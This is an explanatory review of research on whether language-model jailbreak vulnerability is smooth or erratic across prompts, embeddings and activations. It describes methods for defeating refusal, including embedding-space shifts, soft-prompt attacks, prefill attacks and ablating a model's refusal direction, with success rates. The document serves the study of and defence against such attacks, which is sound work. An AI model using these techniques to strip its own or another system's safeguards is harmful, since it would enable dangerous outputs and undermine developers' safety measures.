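# Is vulnerability to jailbreaks smooth or erratic across a language model's input space?

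## What would it mean for jailbreak vulnerability to be smooth or erratic?

A large language model is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train these models to turn down, or *refuse*, requests for harmful help, for instance with weapons or fraud. Some inputs still make a safety-trained model produce content that it learned to refuse, and such an input is called a *jailbreak*. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak by the attacker's intention, as a prompting attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Effect matters more than intention when studying where failures lie, because a rewording that draws out a harmful answer by accident is also a failure.

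Jailbreaks are much harder to find on some models than on others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in some field of misuse. In July 2026 their random search found 63 on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counts like these don't show how the failures are arranged. The prompts that jailbreak a model could form wide regions in which similar prompts fail alike, or they could be scattered, so that changing one character turns a refusal into a harmful answer or the reverse. "Smooth" and "erratic" are loose names for these two patterns. Defining them precisely requires a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt and a measure of the distance between prompts.

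### The quantity: failure probability

Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures raise the chance of drawing less probable tokens.

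The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers from one model to one prompt and got no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failures in its tests became rarer at low temperature but did not disappear.

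So the thing to map is a probability. Write p(x) for the *failure probability* of prompt x: the chance that one sampled answer to x is harmful, with the model, the temperature and all other settings fixed. In symbols,

p(x) = Σ Pr(y | x), with the sum running over all harmful answers y,

where Pr(y | x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of y, one after another. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Researchers estimate p(x) by drawing answers and counting.

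A prompt that looks safe after a few draws may only have a small p(x), so estimating p(x) can take many draws. A prompt with p(x) = 0.05 gets through five draws without a failure about 77% of the time, since 0.95 to the fifth power is 0.77. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The model gave no harmful answer in five tries on 4,923 of the prompts, but 790 of those produced at least one in a separate run of 150 tries.

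A person or model, called a *judge*, also has to identify which answers are harmful, and judges make mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two humans and a model judge all gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 prompt-answer pairs (90%).

What such errors do to a map of p(x) follows from a formula in Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a judge catches a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, then the failure rate it reports is, on average,

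measured rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p).

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a rise in the true failure rate from 0 to 1 is measured as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Error rates that are the same across the input space therefore make differences in vulnerability look slightly smaller. Error rates that vary across it are worse, because they can create apparent differences where none exist. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail exactly half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each measures their failure rates as 0.60 and 0.46. The researchers suspect that adversarial suffixes, the often meaningless strings that some attacks append to a request, cause more false positives than ordinary prose. If so, judge error accounts for part of the apparent boundary around such attacks.

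Most papers report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of prompts, for which an attack yields a harmful answer. These two shares can differ greatly. A prompt with p(x) = 0.01 yields a harmful answer in 1% of single attempts, but an attacker who may try 392 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%. (The number 392 comes from a published attack that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined.) An attack success rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A rate of 20% could come from a model that fails one time in five on every prompt, or from one that always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest.

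A *failure region* brings the shape back. It is the set of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

{x : p(x) > τ}.

The choice of τ can make a region appear or disappear. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped prompts on a square grid by how indirectly they ask and how much authority they claim. It gave each cell a harm score between 0 and 1, which is a judge's confidence that the answer is harmful and so is related to p(x) but not the same. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, so it had no failure region at τ = 0.5. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, ran the model again with τ = 0.30, and 7 of the 14 filled cells scored above that threshold.

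### Four distances between prompts

Take three harmless questions:

- "How do I clean a coat?"
- "How do I clean a boat?"
- "What is the best way to wash a jacket?"

The coat and boat questions differ by one letter but ask about different things. The only word the coat question shares with the jacket question is "a", though the two ask nearly the same thing. Which pair is closer depends on how we measure distance, and research on jailbreaks uses at least four measures.

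| Distance | What it compares | Coat and boat | Coat and jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | characters or tokens that must change | one character | almost the whole sentence |
| Token-embedding distance | the vectors that stand for the tokens, position by position | one word's vectors differ | no direct comparison, as the lengths differ |
| Sentence-embedding distance | one vector for each whole text | farther apart | close |
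| Activation distance | vectors the model computes at a given layer and position | depends on the layer | depends on the layer |

*Edit distance* is the only one of the four that compares the text directly, and it changes in whole steps. A *token embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input. One can change this vector by any amount, but nearly every resulting vector corresponds to no token, so no user could type it. A *sentence embedding* comes from a separate model that places texts of similar meaning near each other. An *activation* is the language model's internal vector at a given layer and token position as it processes the prompt. It starts as the token embedding and each layer changes it, so two prompts can be close at one layer and far apart at another. Much work on activations studies a single direction, the refusal direction, which is the difference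 between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts.

"Smooth" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure the distance between prompts. Suppose a model answers every question about clothes and refuses every question about boats. Measured by sentence embedding, its behavior is smooth, with one large region of answers, one large region of refusals and a single border between them. But the same model looks erratic when measured by edit distance, because changing "coat" to "boat" can turn an answer into a refusal. Two papers that disagree about smoothness may therefore only have chosen different distances. Munshi and colleagues limit their statements about continuity to the trait grid or sentence embeddings, and explicitly exclude edit distance.

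### How steep, and how far

The usual measure of steepness is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a function's value per unit of distance between two inputs:

L = max |p(x) − p(x′)| / d(x, x′), over all pairs of different prompts x and x′.

A small L means that p(x) cannot change much between near neighbours, but L can only be interpreted relative to the distance d. Under edit distance, L is at most 1 for every model, because any two different prompts are at least one edit apart and p stays between 0 and 1. L = 1 is therefore the worst case, where a single edit to some prompt turns certain refusal into certain failure.

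Bhatt and colleagues measured L for the harm score on their trait grid, whose sides have length 1. They got 6.13 for GPT-5-Mini. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, they got 11.44 from a run that filled 9 cells and 23.63 from a run that filled 82. At a slope of 23.63, the score could swing across its entire range within a distance of 0.042. Neighbouring cells on a 25-by-25 grid are about 0.04 apart, so they couldn't have measured a slope much above 25. The 23.63 figure is close to that limit, and the true constant could be far higher. Such measurements are lower bounds, and they tend to rise as more cells fill up.

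It is tempting to ask whether p(x) is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. For tested prompts the answer is always available and tells one nothing. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a classical result, the Tietze extension theorem, supplies a continuous function through any finite set of prompt scores. A second one, due to McShane and Whitney, supplies a function whose Lipschitz constant is no larger than the steepest slope already in the data. The recipe is short. If the tested prompts x₁, x₂, … have scores g(x₁), g(x₂), … and L is that steepest slope, then

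F(x) = the smallest of the values g(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ)

passes through every score. One can picture an upward-opening cone standing on each data point, with F as the lowest surface among them. The recipe works on any data whatever. A thousand prompts whose outcomes came from coin tosses would get their continuous surface too.

A contour plot drawn through grid cells would look like a surface whether or not the behaviour it maps is smooth, so its appearance doesn't by itself support Munshi and colleagues' claim that model behaviours form smooth surfaces. They themselves describe one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as a mosaic in which small changes flip the outcome.

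The useful questions are how steep the function is and over what distance outcomes stay correlated. To answer the second, one can collect many pairs of prompts a distance r apart, check how well one prompt's failure probability predicts the other's, and repeat for larger r. For the coin-toss prompts, the correlation is zero at every distance, and interpolation does not change this. Correlation describes the typical pair, while the Lipschitz constant L, which measures steepness, describes the worst. A landscape that is flat except for one cliff has a very large L but strong correlation almost everywhere, so reporting either number alone would mislead.

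### How a gradual change can look like a switch

Suppose a model computes a hidden score s for each prompt, negative on the side of refusal and positive on the side of compliance, and suppose that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−ks)),

where k sets how sharply probability responds to the score. A small rewording moves s from −0.2 to 0.2. With k = 2, p goes from 0.40 to 0.60, and a tester would need dozens of samples to notice. With k = 50, p goes from 0.00005 to 0.99995. The tester sees a refusal, changes a word, sees a harmful answer and concludes that the model has flipped. Yet the formula is the same continuous curve in both cases. The steepest slope of p is k/4, so 0.5 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. To climb from 0.1 to 0.9, p needs s to move by 2.2 when k is 2, but by only 0.09 when k is 50. If no available rewording moves s by less than 0.09, the slope is there and nobody can stand on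 it.

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures something similar in real models. It takes the two most probable answers to a prompt and squares the difference between their log-probabilities. This margin reflects how strongly the model favors its top answer, and it falls to zero exactly where the top answer changes. The margin can shrink gradually even though the answer switches all at once. However, it also reaches zero between two refusals with different wording, not only between refusal and compliance.

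Temperature acts like the inverse of k. If a single token decided between refusing and complying, and s were the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens, then k would be 1 divided by the temperature. Raising the temperature would pull every p towards one half. Chouldechova and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, the success probability of many prompts fell, while that of others rose slightly from practically zero. The match with the toy model is loose because a real answer requires sampling hundreds of tokens.

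At the other end, greedy decoding makes k infinite. Every p(x) is then 0 or 1, so any change in p(x) is a jump, however smoothly the hidden score varies. Flips seen at temperature zero are therefore weak evidence that the hidden score itself is erratic.

The scale used to plot p also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to attack anything, and estimated the failure probability of every version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewording of one request raised p from about 0.00000014 to 0.0014, a factor of ten thousand. On an ordinary scale, that is a change of about a thousandth, which crosses no threshold most testers would set. For another request, the worst rewording raised p from a similar starting point to 0.28, a large change on any scale. The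 toy formula produces both results. When s is far below zero, p is close to exp(ks), so each equal step in s multiplies p by the same factor. A gradual rise in s can therefore increase p by several orders of magnitude, but on an ordinary scale the increase is barely visible until the last few steps.

### Three questions inside one word

Someone who calls vulnerability smooth may mean that p(x) varies gradually, that failure regions are wide, or that nearby tests predict failures. These claims are related, but one can be true when another is false.

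If p varies gradually, a failure region must have some width. For example, if a prompt has p(x) = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, every prompt within a distance of 0.4/L is also in the failure region, because p cannot fall to 0.5 any sooner. But a wide region can still have steep edges. On the map that Munshi and colleagues drew for Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells scored above 0.5, and a few narrow channels of lower scores cut through them. A tester could call this very wide region smooth or erratic, depending on where the tests fell.

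Vulnerability can be erratic under edit distance and still be easy to predict. A model might comply with any request that ends in a question mark and refuse the same request when it ends in a full stop. Changing that one character would always flip the outcome, so the failures would be as erratic as possible under edit distance. But after seeing twenty examples, anyone could predict how the model would respond to the next request.

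Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether nearby prompts help predict failures. They took prompts that had shown no failure in five answers and ranked them by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours in sentence-embedding space had failed. The top tenth of the ranking held hidden failures at 2.3 times the average rate for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.8 times for Gemma 3n E4B. A trained predictor did slightly better on Qwen, where 41% of its top tenth went on to fail, compared with 16% overall. Nearby prompts therefore do help predict failures, but most of the prompts flagged by the best method still produced no failure in 150 answers. The comparison also excluded prompts with the same underlying intent, so the result reflects similarity between different requests and is little evidence about whether two wordings of one request fail together.

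A *certificate* is a proved bound on failure for all inputs that meet stated conditions. It often covers untested prompts by limiting how fast p can rise between them and tested ones, so it weakens as p gets steeper. *Red teaming*, the structured search for flaws in a system, can support claims about untested prompts only where failure regions are wide enough for the tests to hit or regular enough for testers to predict new failures from known ones.

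## Does refusal change gradually when the input vectors are moved continuously?

A researcher with a copy of the model can move the token embeddings in small steps from one prompt to another and record where the model stops refusing. Experiments that only change the text can't test these intermediate points.

### Running a model on vectors that match no token

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks each one up in a table, the embedding matrix. The smallest Llama 2 model, for instance, has a table of 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers for each. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on those numbers. The central operation, *attention*, mixes information from other positions into each position of the prompt. At position t it computes

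y_t = Σ w_ts · v_s, with w_ts proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where the vectors q, k and v come from multiplying the inputs by learned matrices, d is a fixed scaling number, and the weights w_ts add up to 1. Nothing in the formula requires an input to be an entry in the table. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, ran six trained models on vectors that match no token, without changing any weights.

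Every step of this arithmetic is continuous, so the next-token probabilities are continuous in the input vectors. The failure probability p is also continuous if the temperature is above zero and answers have a maximum length, because p is then a finite sum of products of those probabilities. Refusal therefore always changes gradually in this strict sense, but continuity alone does not determine how steep p is.

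*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that no Lipschitz constant holds for attention across all inputs. For example, take three positions whose vectors are the single numbers x, R and −R, and let the first position's output be the average of these numbers, each weighted in proportion to exp(x times that number). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. Increasing x slightly shifts weight towards R, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. This rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it has no upper limit because R can be arbitrarily large.

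This problem is less severe for real prompts, because the embedding table is finite, so its vectors have a maximum length, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded region (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review). But the known bounds are loose for ordinary text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound that grows with the square root of the prompt's length, but reports growth of only about the fourth root for real text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. Going from 1 token to 256 multiplies the square root by 16 and the fourth root by 4. Specially built inputs did reach the square-root rate, so the bound is accurate for the worst case.

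The bound gets looser with depth because the bounds for each layer multiply. If each of 32 layers could at most double a distance, the bound for the whole stack would be 2³², or about 4 billion. That would allow p to go from 0 to 1 within a billionth of a unit, so the bound rules out nothing about a given prompt's neighbours. Finding out how steep p is near real prompts requires measurement.

### Blends of two words

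Marro and colleagues measured how a model's output changes along the straight line between the vectors for two words. They blended the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and put each blend into a question such as whether the fruit is red. Llama 3's answer moved smoothly from yes to no. When they asked for the blend's most common colour, several models favoured green partway along, rather than red or yellow.

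A larger test used 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions for each pair, and 40 steps from one object to the other. For each question, the researchers took the steepest slope of the answer's probability along the path and divided it by the total range of that probability:

sharpness = max |f′(t)| / (max f − min f).

On a path of length 1, a steady change scores 1, and a jump within a single step scores about 40.

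| Model | Average sharpness | Share of questions usable |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Medium | 9.28 | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.01 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.45 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.40 | 84% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.09 | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.96 | 74% |

All six averages are far below 40, so the typical change was gradual rather than sudden. If the probabilities followed the toy model's logistic curve, the rise from 10% to 90% of the range would take up about 22% of the path in Llama 3 and 12% in Phi 3.

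The ranking of models is less secure. In their text, Marro and colleagues single out Llama 2 and Gemma 2 as the sharpest, but their figures put Phi 3 first and Gemma 2 fourth. A question was usable only if both versions had the same number of tokens, so the two sharpest models were tested on fewer questions than the others, and on a different set. Dividing by the range also means that a fluctuation between 0.50 and 0.51 can score as high as a full change from yes to no.

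On about 21% of the questions, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some blend was at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. This matters more for safety testing than the averages do, because if refusal behaved the same way, a tester could find both ends of a path safe and still miss a failure in the middle.

However, these experiments did not test refusal. They used ordinary questions about things like fruit, animals and drinks, and measured the probability of a single word, whereas p depends on a whole answer. They show that trained models can respond gradually to vectors that were absent from their training, but not whether safety training makes refusal change just as gradually.

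### From refusal to nonsense

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, gave Llama-2-7B-chat ten harmful requests, shifted the input vectors in a fixed direction by steadily larger amounts, and sorted the answers by type. The answers fell into three zones in a regular order. With small shifts, the model still refused. With larger shifts, it entered what the researchers call an uncertain zone, where it gave a mixture of harmful answers, partly harmful answers and harmless remarks on the same topic. With still larger shifts, it answered a different question or produced repetitive or garbled text. The same zones appeared along every direction the researchers sampled.

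A simple model accounts for the order. Let r(t) be the chance of refusal after a shift of size t, and u(t) the chance that the model still interprets the request correctly. A harmful answer needs both compliance and a correct interpretation, so if the two are independent,

p(t) = (1 − r(t)) · u(t).

If refusal fades before the meaning is lost, p starts low because the model refuses, rises as refusals fade, and falls again as the output becomes nonsense. For example, p is 0.81 at the point where r has dropped to 0.1 and u is still 0.9. If the meaning were lost first, p would stay low along the whole path. On the first reading, Llama 2's refusals were more fragile than its understanding of the request.

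Yuan and colleagues' description of the progression as linear and predictable applies only to the order of the zones. Within the uncertain zone, harmful answers appeared in separate clusters, whose positions the researchers treat as unknown. The path is therefore orderly only at a coarse scale. If the model sampled its answers at random, some of the patchiness within the zone is due to chance, and p itself could be smoother than the map of answers.

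They then searched six models for harmful answers to 150 requests. The search succeeded on an average of 96% of the requests at temperature 1 and 78% at temperature 0. The rate fell most for Llama-3.1-8B, from 99% to 62%. The search could try up to 20 directions and stopped at the first harmful answer. A single narrow cluster was therefore enough for a success, so these rates are not evidence of wide failure regions.

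Temperature also affected how far the vectors had to move. On Llama 2, the average successful shift was 2.35 at temperature 1 and 17.04 at temperature 0. The toy model predicts this, since under greedy decoding the output remains a refusal until compliance becomes more likely. The border of the harmful zone depends partly on the sampling settings, even along the same path through the vectors.

### A claim of discontinuity

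In *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks*, Paim, Mansilha and colleagues (2025), by contrast, attribute jailbreaks to breaks in a model's internal space, in regions where training data were sparse. They put ten harmful requests to each of seven unnamed models, allowing up to five turns per request. The attacks succeeded in 59 of the 70 cases, and one model accounted for nine of the eleven failures.

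To measure a discontinuity, a researcher compares the outputs for two nearby inputs, then moves the inputs closer together and checks whether the difference shrinks. Paim and colleagues could not do this because they used only public interfaces, with no access to weights or internal vectors. They inferred the discontinuities from the success of the attacks. The attacks combined rare wording with several other techniques, so a success doesn't even show that the rare wording mattered.

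Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the arithmetic of a transformer, in which the next-token probabilities are a continuous function of the input vectors. Two weaker versions could still be true. A chat service may place a filter around the model, and a filter that blocks everything above a cut-off score does create a jump. Or p may be unusually steep where training data were sparse, which could be tested on an open model by comparing slopes around rare and common wordings. Paim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and on smoothness they offer a hypothesis that measurements do not yet support.

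### The empty space between tokens

Even a perfect map of the vector space would leave open whether behavior changes gradually across text, because tokens are isolated points in that space. On the line from "apples" to "bananas", only the two ends are words. When Marro and colleagues asked the models to repeat a blended word, no token stood out except those for the two fruits. Someone typing a prompt can reach only the two ends, where the model answers yes or no, and not the vectors between them, where the answer changes gradually.

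If p has Lipschitz constant L, replacing one token with another at distance D changes p by at most L · D, which is informative only when L · D is less than 1. On the word paths, the steepest slope times the length of the path was typically 5 to 9 times the whole range of the output, so the change fits easily between two words. Similarly, the harmful stretch of a path like Yuan and colleagues' may contain no usable prompt.

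*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) compared how hard it is to find harmful vectors and harmful text on five open models. The vector search took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average and succeeded on every request. Four methods that search for text took 213 to 2,216 seconds, roughly 180 to 2,000 times as long, and often failed. The contrast was greatest on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breaking, where the three text methods tested never succeeded.

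Schwinn and colleagues also replaced the successful vectors with the nearest real tokens, but this did not produce an effective attack. A harmful point in vector space therefore need not have a harmful prompt next to it. They put no limit on how far the vectors could move, so the 100% success rate shows that harmful points exist, but not how close they are to ordinary prompts.

Searching through text may take longer than searching through vectors because harmful prompts are rare among the possible strings of tokens, or because they are common but hard to find. A search through vectors can follow the slope of p in small steps, whereas a search through text has to propose whole-token swaps and test whether they help. Slow search is therefore weak evidence that failures in text are scattered.

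### Does training on vectors protect against text?

A second way to gauge the gap between input vectors and text is to train a model to resist small shifts of those vectors, then attack it with text. If the two spaces were largely unrelated, the training would not help against such attacks.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, were early to try this on chat models. For each harmful request x, their method looks for the small shift δ that most raises the probability of a chosen harmful answer ŷ. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

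log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ),

where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer and y is a refusal. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the worst point nearby. Unlike the random noise that some other defences add to embeddings, δ is a deliberate worst case. A further term, or a link to the original model, keeps the model from refusing everything.

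The shifts were only 5% to 10% of the average length of a token's vector. Two vectors of that length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a shift covered 4% to 7% of the distance between them. Yet the trained models also became much more resistant to three kinds of text attack, and the training needed 299 times less computation than an earlier method that used text attacks throughout. The training protected against prompts far outside the small neighbourhoods it used. That would be surprising if every failure were isolated, although some of the benefit may come from more practice at refusing.

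Follow-up work confirms the effect but shows that it varies by model and attack. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models this way and tested each against six text attacks. The success rate of one attack that searches for adversarial suffixes fell from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2. Another suffix attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose slightly, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

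Some models also gave much worse answers after the training. Mistral's answers were better than a reference model's 91% of the time before training and 16% of the time after. Its resistance to attacks may come partly from being worse at answering anything. Qwen 2.5 is a more convincing case, because the suffix attack's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6% while the share of its answers that were better than the reference model's fell only from 91% to 77%.

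Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why the protection carries over. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and they prove an upper bound on its error under attack. The bound's main term is proportional to

Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where ε is the size of the shifts in training, and the σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, with σ_min the smallest. With the σᵢ held fixed, a larger ε gives a smaller bound. But the attacker in this theorem changes the inputs by continuous amounts too. The proof connects one continuous space to another, and the step from vectors to separate tokens, which is where the difficulty lies, is missing from it.

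There is also evidence that small shifts of the vectors don't cover everything that text can do. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that improved on purely continuous training by adding some text attacks, with a similar running time.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found no benefit from inserting adjustable vectors into training examples in a related setting, prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on fixed text examples, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. In six set-ups that inserted adjustable vectors into those examples, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time. In one of the six, the model's score on a knowledge test fell to 25.9%, from 46.5% before any training.

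This result is weaker evidence against carry-over than it first appears. The adjustable vectors were added to the prompt, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues slightly shifted the vectors of existing tokens. The benchmark's attacks also did not adapt to the trained model. Text training had already brought the benchmark score down to 1.8%, leaving little room for improvement, although models with similarly low scores have failed more than 95% of the time against attacks that do adapt. Chen and colleagues returned to text attacks for the rest of their experiments, partly because they were considering attackers who can only supply text.

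## Does one internal direction separate refusal from compliance?

The experiments on input vectors showed refusal fading along some paths, but not what changes inside the model as this happens. If a model computed a single internal score for refusal, the toy model's hidden score s would be a real quantity that researchers could measure for any prompt.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started the search for such a score. They computed the refusal direction r from each model's activations h(x) on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

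r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over the harmful prompts H − (1/|S|) Σ h(x) over the harmless prompts S.

The researchers took the activations at the template tokens, which come after the user's instruction and before the model's answer. Each combination of layer and template token gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on another set of prompts.

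They tested it in two ways. *Ablation* removes the direction from every activation, at all layers and positions:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. *Steering*, or activation addition, adds r at a single layer:

h′ = h + r.

The tests covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and few of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction made them answer harmful requests, and steering with it made them refuse harmless ones. When steered, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

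Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the weights of six models and tested the modified models on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 72B's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 78.0%. With its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Llama 2 70B's rate rose only from 0% to 4.4%, but it reached 62.9% without that prompt. Llama 2 therefore has some way of giving safe answers that doesn't depend on this direction.

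### What a flat border would imply

Suppose that refusal depended on this direction alone. The hidden score, negative on the side of refusal, would be

s(x) = b − r̂ · h(x),

where b is a cut-off. The border s = 0 is then a flat surface in activation space, at right angles to r̂. The size of s is the distance from the prompt's activation to that surface, so one run of the model gives every prompt a margin, with no need to sample answers. Moving the activation by a vector δ changes s by −r̂ · δ, which is never more than the length of δ. On the toy model's logistic curve with k = 2, a prompt at s = −3 has a failure probability of 0.0025. Moving it two units towards the border raises this to 0.12, and moving it four units raises it to 0.88.

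The linear picture does not make p smooth across text. The score may change gently with the activation, but the model computes the activation from the text through many layers. If one edit can move the activation by at most L_h, it can change p by up to (k/4) · L_h, and the linear picture puts no limit on L_h. Adversarial suffixes, for example, suppress the signal along r̂ by changing only the text.

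Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, recorded a jump of this kind in a study of *prefill* attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer. Without a prefill, the activation at the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer had an average projection of 2.80 on a direction for harmfulness. A short affirmative prefill lowered it to 0.22, but a harmless one introducing a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82. Kwon concludes that the projection partly depends on which word is at that position. Some of the large shift caused by these few words may therefore be unrelated to refusal.

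Changing the activations while keeping the text fixed is a more direct test for gradual change. Kwon added the harmfulness direction back during prefill attacks on 100 harmful requests. This restored refusal on none of them at half strength and on 41% at full strength. In another comparison, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 increased restored refusals from 48% to 74%, but also increased refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 28%. At a strength of 2, the output broke down.

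Kwon calls the gap between half and full strength a threshold. Under greedy decoding, however, the model either refuses a given prompt or doesn't, so each rate is the share of prompts that have crossed their own thresholds. A hidden score that rises steadily with strength would produce the same rates if no prompt's threshold lay below half strength.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it towards set goals. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers.

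The resulting vectors had fewer side effects than the difference of averages. Removing the difference of averages from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised vector lowered it only to 67.9. The difference of averages apparently mixes refusal with other features, so it measures margins imperfectly.

The researchers then searched for whole families of directions. A *concept cone* is the set of all vectors

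λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are at right angles to each other and every vector in the set controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Steering results of this kind are compatible with a flat border. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the border, pointing towards refusal. Adding α · v to an activation moves it towards refusal by α (w · v), so every unit vector v less than 90 degrees from w steers towards refusal. A vector at 60 degrees needs twice the strength that w would for the same effect. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can all lie about 63 degrees from w, and each would work as a steering vector.

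Ablation is harder to reconcile with one flat border. If w is an equal mixture of five directions and the refusal signal lies along w, removing one of the five takes away only a fifth of the signal. But Wollschläger and colleagues trained each basis direction so that removing it alone would switch off refusal. A single flat border could explain this only if prompts lie so close to it that losing a fifth of the signal moves them across, or if removals at successive layers compound.

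They also applied a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected across layers. Several refusal directions passed. This is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, although an optimiser searches for any vector that works, including ones the model may never use on ordinary prompts.

The study's definition of a refusal direction also requires the probability of refusal to rise monotonically with steering strength. A monotonic increase can still include a jump, so a direction could meet this requirement even if the model switches abruptly from compliance to refusal.

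### Eleven refusal directions

Models decline requests for many reasons besides safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction, as a difference of averages, for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets concerned crime or hate speech, while others contained incomplete questions or requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees). A few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

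Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often it refused. The researchers assembled 200 prompts on which the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. After steering along any one of the directions, it refused at least 92% of each kind. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. One direction produced disclaimers about not being human, and another produced brief expressions of confusion.

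Saturation explains part of this agreement, since a model that refuses almost everything looks the same whatever caused the refusals. At lower strengths, where the results are more informative, the directions still followed broadly the same trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had almost no effect on Qwen 7B at the reported strength.

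Ablation gave different results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing, for some of the directions.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
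| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

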